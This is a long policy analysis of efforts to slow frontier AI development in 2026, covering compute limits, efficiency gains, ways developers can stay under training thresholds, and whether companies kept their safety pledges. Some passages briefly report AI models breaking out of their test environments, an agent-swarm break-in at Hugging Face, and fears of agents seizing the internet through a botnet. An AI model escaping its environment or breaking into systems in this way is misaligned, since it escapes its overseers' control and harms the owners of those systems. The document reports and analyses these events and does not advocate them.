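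Earlier shortages did not stop Chinese developers from releasing models. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the compute to meet demand (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). Three months later it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable model of that size (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). At least in this case, the company lost customers because of the shortage but still released a better model. It might have done more with more chips, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

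On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models with two to three trillion. By the training formula, a model of that size needs roughly a third of the compute of the larger ones, assuming the same number of tokens and the same share of parameters in use.

Chips that Chinese companies can't rent may also go to other customers. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The rule may therefore slow Chinese developers while making compute cheaper for American ones.

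### Better methods on the same chips

The main weakness of compute limits is that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a government froze the supply of hardware at the end of 2026, and the compute needed fell by two-thirds every year. Training a model as capable as GLM-5.4 would take 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations at first, 2.4 × 10²⁵ after one year and 8 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below the EU's reporting threshold. After three years, a developer still using 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations per run could train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start.

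AI models are usually estimated to become about three times more efficient each year, but this figure is very uncertain. In 2024 Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses this as one of its four estimates of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold, by measuring how much the price of running open models had fallen for a given test score and removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

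In February 2026, Anson Ho, who had worked on some of the earlier estimates, gave a much higher one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, which included post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold. He warned that companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and that changing a statistical assumption can alter some estimates nearly tenfold.

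The newest experiment suggests the opposite. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about seven million times fewer than the example model, and the experiment left out post-training and companies' secret methods.

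How much a freeze on training compute would achieve depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Researchers multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount that would have produced the same model with the old methods. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow tenfold if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, and if it stayed constant.

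| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute stays constant | Remaining rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 12 months | 43 months | 29% |
| 3-fold | 10 months | 25 months | 41% |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 12 months | 59% |

A freeze would slow progress considerably in every row without stopping it. The last row may be closest to the situation in late 2026. Most of these estimates rely on data from before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast, and AI now does much of the research into better methods.

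### Whether better methods need more compute

A freeze would probably also slow the search for better methods, although the table assumes it would not. Researchers need compute for experiments, and some methods work well only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. At the scale of frontier models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale.

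If much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using old ideas at larger scale, a compute freeze would slow that progress too. With small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware. The evidence is thin because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so their results for frontier models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

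Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects growth in scale to explain little of the progress AI companies see in their algorithms. He guesses that they measure this progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson adds that a shortage of compute did not limit the twofold speedup METR estimated. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits research, but still thinks a shortage could slow research later. A freeze would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the table indicates, but nobody has measured by how much.

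### Capability that a training threshold misses

A cap on pretraining would miss much of what has improved models recently. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining loss, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

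Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from using more compute for inference, when the model answers questions, because o1 generates more reasoning before it responds.

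Regulators can count reinforcement learning toward a training compute threshold, and its share of compute has been growing fast. But if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining, two models with the same total compute can have very different abilities. Longer thinking and tools such as web search also improve a model's performance after training, when a training threshold no longer applies. A limit on the total number of chips would affect all of these uses of compute.

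Distillation is harder to count. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student, so a developer could keep a very large model in-house and sell a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Z.AI's difficulties suggest that safeguards against distillation can partly prevent rivals from exploiting this gap, but those safeguards don't stop a company from distilling its own models.

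### Smaller and more scattered training runs

As methods and chips improve, regulators have to monitor smaller amounts of compute to detect the training of models with a given level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that monitoring either cover a large share of the world's compute from the start or expand over time. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. Together with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.1 million in three years.

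Latecomers may catch up even faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. By this measure, the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two months. After a year, matching the example model would take only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A cap could still delay the first model at a new level of capability, but the world would then have much less time before many others could build one.

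Developers can also split a training run among several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically combines its results with those of the other sites. The less often they need to do this, the farther apart the sites can be. A developer would need about 27 data centers to assemble 20,000 H100s without exceeding the American limit at any one site. The US rule adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network and operate as a unit. Morrison Foerster considers how to add up this compute a key issue for public comment. If a developer rented from 27 separate companies and linked the sites only through its own software, it would look like a small customer to each company.

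### What developers could do without a government

Without a law, developers could publish the compute used for each model, agree on a maximum for training runs, or limit the share of chips that goes to capability research. They could also let an embedded evaluator see how they allocate their chips. Limits could also be based on measures other than compute. Pachocki has proposed common limits based on perplexity, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a compute cap would miss, but it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

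Cloud companies and chipmakers could take part through their contracts. A cloud company could require customers to declare large training runs, and Nvidia could add location checks to its chips. A customer that disliked the terms could go to a less demanding supplier, though there are few alternatives for the most advanced chips.

Only a state can impose limits on developers that haven't agreed to them, because export licenses, compulsory monitoring, fines and access to an unwilling company's records all require legal authority. But governments have so far used these powers for other purposes. The EU's threshold triggers safety duties without limiting the size of a training run, and the US rule restricts compute for China but doesn't limit how much American developers can buy.

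## What developers have promised to do

No government yet limits how fast American developers may improve their models, so a slowdown in 2026 depends on the developers' own commitments. Much of what they have published about slowing down is not binding. Some statements are requests to a government, and others describe what every company should do once they all agree.

### The parts of a commitment

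A commitment needs a required action and a trigger, the event that brings it into force. Someone has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and ideally someone else checks that decision. Most commitments also have ways out. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until its filters reliably block such requests. The trigger is a test result, and the action is to withhold the model. The company's own staff probably run the test, its chief executive decides what the result means, and an outside auditor may or may not see it. The company can also rewrite the promise if it becomes inconvenient.

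The triggers for these promises range from measurements to judgments. A threshold based on the number of training operations is hard to dispute, but a company decides for itself what counts as "unacceptable risk", and pressure from rivals gives it a reason to interpret the phrase narrowly. Amodei's most sweeping promise has this weakness. In his second essay on pacing, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise is drastic and makes no exception for competitors, but it takes effect only if Anthropic changes its own opinion. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it, which also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what evidence would change his mind.

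The action a commitment requires determines which part of development slows down, and for how long. Some actions end on a fixed date and others end when the company meets a condition. Anthropic combined the two in November 2026 when it postponed pretraining of its next model to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A condition protects people better than a date when the safety work takes longer than planned, but a company that judges its own progress can declare the condition met too early.

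A safety threshold doesn't slow development unless the developer has to do something when it is reached. In the weeks before that announcement, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It continued the research and only later introduced a 14-day wait before new models could take part in it.

### Company frameworks and their exceptions for rivals

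The most detailed commitments are in the developers' safety frameworks. In its current framework, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a promise to adopt stronger protections if other developers do so or if it has a clear lead. Its commitment now depends on what competitors do as well as how dangerous the model is. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is clear, though its one-point advantage over OpenAI in October would probably not qualify.

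Both conditions have some support in the models of the race, where a company with a large lead can be more cautious and companies hold back as long as their rivals do. But under the second strategy, known as grim trigger, a company starts by holding back, whereas a company with an exception like Anthropic's starts at full speed and slows down only after others have. If every developer has such an exception, they can all keep their promises without any of them slowing down.

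Other developers wrote similar exceptions into their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before the company released a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Models with "Critical" capability also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI could relax these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but first had to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

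Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, from the same month, required the company to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. But Meta counted only catastrophes that its own model would uniquely enable, so a risk may no longer count once a rival's model offers the same dangerous help. xAI's August 2025 framework relied on test scores that a model had to reach before deployment, and so did not restrict training.

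Each of the first three exceptions gives the least careful frontier developer some power to lower the standard for the others. OpenAI's was the narrowest, and the company had to announce any change.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is named after the term that Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Its text is one page long, followed by a page of signatures.

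Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and keep it from breaking into other systems |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
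| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes the problems |

The clause about breaking into other systems followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments.

Most of the accord is about checking. It sets no limit on speed, requires no delay, and specifies no level of danger at which a company must stop. Companies have to fix the problems that their auditors find, and a cautious company might hold back a model until it had done so, but the accord allows companies to continue training in the meantime. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry, so its signature could have affected compute, but none of the accord's four layers concerns how many chips a developer buys.

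The accord also contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu.

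The government's other voluntary arrangement affects only the release of models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a review of "covered frontier models" before they reach the public (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). A developer that waits for the review can keep using the model in its own research, so even full participation might not slow the growth of capability.

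### How much the accord could achieve

Gan expects no slowdown from the accord because signing it doesn't change how much a company gains from speeding up. The audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but companies in his model then race harder. If all three companies in the model spent 25% of their compute on safety, they would spend the other 75% on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up, because it omits revenue from customers and so allows companies to spend all their compute on research, leaving none to serve customers.

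Audits could also make safety research more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and the companies kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In Gan's model, the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement. That response is more plausible than the companies abandoning their customers.

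Even a moderate limit on speed would achieve more. The best common rule that delays the end of rapid progress by no more than 12 months would cut the chance of catastrophe to 47% without any extra safety research. Turning the accord into law would not have this effect, because it would require companies to carry out the audits but still let them choose their own speed.

Gan does not measure how well the audits would work. The audits might prevent an accident, such as another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and the model would not show that benefit. His conclusion about pace is more secure because it requires only that the accord does not change the rewards for being first.

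### What employees and executives have proposed

Many people in the industry now support pacing, but Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how it would work. Opponents can therefore attack measures that nobody has suggested, and supporters can claim benefits that a real policy wouldn't have. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon and worries that they will choose a flawed one if nobody has worked out a better one.

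The signatories of the employees' July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, include Amodei and the top scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for anyone to use the tools yet, and none of them promised to work more slowly. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

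Two months later Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, citing the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. First, developers would let evaluators work inside their companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

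Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, who can verify a slowdown, but admitting them doesn't by itself slow development. Amodei left limits on progress to the second step, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

In November he proposed that Congress write five principles into law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, newsletter article).

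| Principle | What the law would require | What it could slow directly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Nothing |
| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outside testers test models and can block them | Training and release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access | Nothing |
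| Speed limit | Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Use of AI in AI research |
| Pacing | Models that pass a capability threshold can't go ahead unless safety and security have made matching gains | Training and release |

The waiting period would slow research more if it applied more often. A developer that trained a much stronger model every six months and waited 90 days could use its newest model in AI research about half of the time. With a 60-day wait, it could use the model two thirds of the time, and with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, more than nine tenths. A fixed wait therefore becomes more restrictive as research gets faster. If a much stronger model arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of AI research until its successor was almost ready.

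Developers could weaken the rule by making many improvements, each too small to start a new waiting period. The AI Futures Project based its estimates on a rule without this gap, so Amodei's version would probably achieve less unless the law required small improvements to be counted together.

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would agree on a limit and need specified safeguards before each step beyond it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Because the limits depend on an agreement among developers, the proposal alone doesn't bind OpenAI to any limit.

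A waiting period ends whether or not researchers have made models safer, while a capability limit lasts until the safeguards exist and so could delay progress for years or hardly at all. OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's principle of pacing are therefore the closest to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies past a certain point advance only as fast as safety allows.

The difficulty is measuring capability. A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed using perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is a precise measure of how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't measure how far the model exceeds people at research or persuasion. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to which distance from human ability, and developers could argue about that decision for as long as they could about a vague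 trigger.

### Whether the proposals protect the leaders

The leading companies may want rules that would keep them in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current winner of the race. He expects the company to revise the proposals if they hinder it. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei did not postpone the company's stock-market listing despite his concern.

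Rules can help a leading developer in several ways. If a law requires an expensive practice that the leader has already paid for, only its rivals face a new cost. Export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, hold back Chinese competitors. Even a slowdown that applies equally to every company can be good for business, because it spares them an expensive contest that none can be sure of winning.

But several of the November proposals would restrict the leaders most. Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, and a capability limit stops whichever company reaches it first while the others catch up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas. A company that wanted lenient rules would be more likely to ask for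 a federal law that prevented states from being stricter.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. However, Anthropic postponed only pretraining. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by just a few days, so the sacrifice may be much smaller than it sounds.

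Anthropic's transfer of staff is more convincing. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. Anthropic gives up the work they would have done on new capabilities, although it can move them back.

The best reply to Karpf is that a speed limit that every frontier developer had to obey would reduce the danger whether the company that proposed it was public-spirited or selfish. Self-interest matters more when companies write the tests, choose the evaluators or decide when a limit should rise, because they can then weaken the rule. Karpf's remedy is government enforcement. He wrote before Amodei's second essay, which moved in that direction by asking for mandatory tests and outsiders with the power to block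 a model.

### What each text requires

The table shows which of the four kinds of slowing each 2026 text requires. "Conditional" means that Anthropic has to act only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead, and "proposed" means that the limit would take effect only through a law or an agreement. Only Anthropic's November measures already apply, and Parekh reports that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

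| Text | Later release | Later or slower training | Less use of AI in AI research | Less spending on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (February) | Conditional | Conditional | No | No |
| Executive order (June) | Only for developers that join the review | No | No | No |
| Employees' statement (July) | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | No | Proposed | Proposed | No |
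| White House Accord (September) | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | No |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November) | No | Proposed | No | No |
| Anthropic's own measures (November) | Until its misuse filters improve | Next pretraining run, until at least January | For 14 days after training | No |

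## Whether voluntary promises have been kept

Anthropic's newest measures are only days old, and nobody can yet say how well the company will keep to its pause in general releases, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But AI companies have been making safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked many of the older ones.

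### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, none of which concerned the pace of AI development. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft, label AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what their models can do.

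In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what a company was doing. A company earned a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

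The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to what it was already doing.

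Companies did best on promises that also served their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The paper gives two averages for protection from theft, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

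These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish what they did, so a zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing, and companies can have good reason to keep security measures private. Other points were too easy to earn. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labeling them, and Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

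The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies themselves report what their commitments changed, for instance six months after making them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Twenty companies eventually signed a second set of commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments are relevant to the pace of AI development. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company promised to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable levels of risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels.

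By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, and one of them, Zhipu (now Z.AI), still had no framework in June 2026. Publishing a document is about the easiest thing a safety commitment can require, so 60% is a poor result.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural for a young industry. More seriously, much of the wording was too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their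 frameworks, and noted that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to have outsiders check their compliance.

### The safety index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of about 4, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

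The experts gave their lowest grades for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. No company scored above D+, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger limit. Axios interpreted this in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) as a voluntary system weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

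A grade is an expert's opinion of a company's whole approach to safety, so it doesn't measure how many promises the company kept. The panel chose its own weights, individual grades are secret, and the organizer favors slower development. Evidence collection ended on June 3, before the White House Accord and the pauses of that autumn. Still, anyone can check the finding about weakened pledges by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

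### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Few promises are as relevant to the pace of AI development, because chips in use for safety research can't also be used to make models more capable.

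*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received that compute, citing people familiar with its work. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team actually received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

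The wording of the promise makes the shortfall harder to measure. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which would be a shrinking share of its total as it acquired more. If its compute tripled every year, the promised chips would make up 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The promise also covered four years, ending in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory have planned to provide most of the compute later.

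That defense is weak, because OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when even the shrinking share would have been several times what the team reportedly got. It had not set yearly amounts or defined which research would count. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team talked to reporters, so a company with happier staff could have broken the same promise unnoticed.

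### Models released before their safety reports

Missing safety reports are much easier to spot. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish reports, including the results of safety tests, for all significant new models within the scope of the commitments. In 2025 several reports came late or not at all:

| Model or product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025, to its highest-paying subscribers | February 25 |
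| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" version | A short one on April 16, a fuller one later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20 |

Each company could argue that it hadn't broken its promises. Google treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment, although anyone could use it. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. The 2023 commitments partly support OpenAI's argument, because the first version covered only models more powerful than any available at the time. xAI hadn't signed the 2023 commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which require companies to be open about how they carry them out.

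The three late reports arrived between three and six weeks after release. The delays were short, but a report on dangerous abilities is most useful before millions of people have access to the model. Publishing a report is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing, yet these companies launched their models without one. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish such reports by the time they release a new frontier model or face fines.

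### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the most explicit promise to slow down. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards required at each level of danger. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the next level. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more compute, so the promise also covered improvements made on the same chips. Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a separate statement that year.

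Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. If a test showed warning signs and the safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training and investigate. If the model really was close to the next level, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its parameters and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

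In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It foresaw loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. But it could amend the policy at any time with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that elects most of its directors.

Anthropic has amended it many times since. The table lists the changes that matter most for pausing.

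| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The maximum time between full rounds of tests rises from three months to six |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it trains models at the current one |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic must delay a model only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
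| April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause in other situations |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research no longer counts as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes to it |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to "pause training until we have implemented" ASL-3 security if a model in training became as capable as one that required it. But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The company had therefore given up part of its 2023 position on competitors nine months before the rewrite that drew public attention.

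The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the general duty to pause. Anthropic must still delay a model if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are all careful. This duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about those rivals and the model is "highly capable", which at the time meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. A duty based on a lead ends once Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. The policy doesn't require any delay in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

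Instead, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months that explains why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the company's board and the trust must both approve it. The April revision added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but this statement of intent doesn't restore the duty.

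### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite besides the fear that careless rivals would set the pace. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results were. Evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

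Anthropic could have made the requirements for higher levels loose enough to meet on its own, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It chose instead to change the promise openly "before we reach these higher levels".

Some of this is persuasive, and the policy had real effects at the level where Anthropic could manage to comply. The company built its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard. But the conditions it cited in 2026 were largely foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause was worth making because of competition, since a company without rivals could slow down whenever it liked.

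### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A company breaks a promise when the conditions for acting arrive and it doesn't act. By this standard, Anthropic has broken only small parts of its policy, as far as outsiders know. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of other tests, an omission that could make a model look less capable than it was. There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever trained a model that should have triggered a pause. It changed the pause promise through the procedure it had announced, before the promise required it to do anything.

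*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the policy change within Anthropic, defends it on the grounds that the company could always revise the policy. The author accepts, however, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong that if the promise had depended on what other companies did, the policy could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the commitments broken.

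The critics are right that rivals, employees and governments could not rely on the promise. It had to hold even when pausing would hurt Anthropic, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that pausing would. Anthropic made a similar but smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. The company argued that theft by insiders added little to the particular dangers the standard addressed. That may well be true, but outsiders had no time to object.

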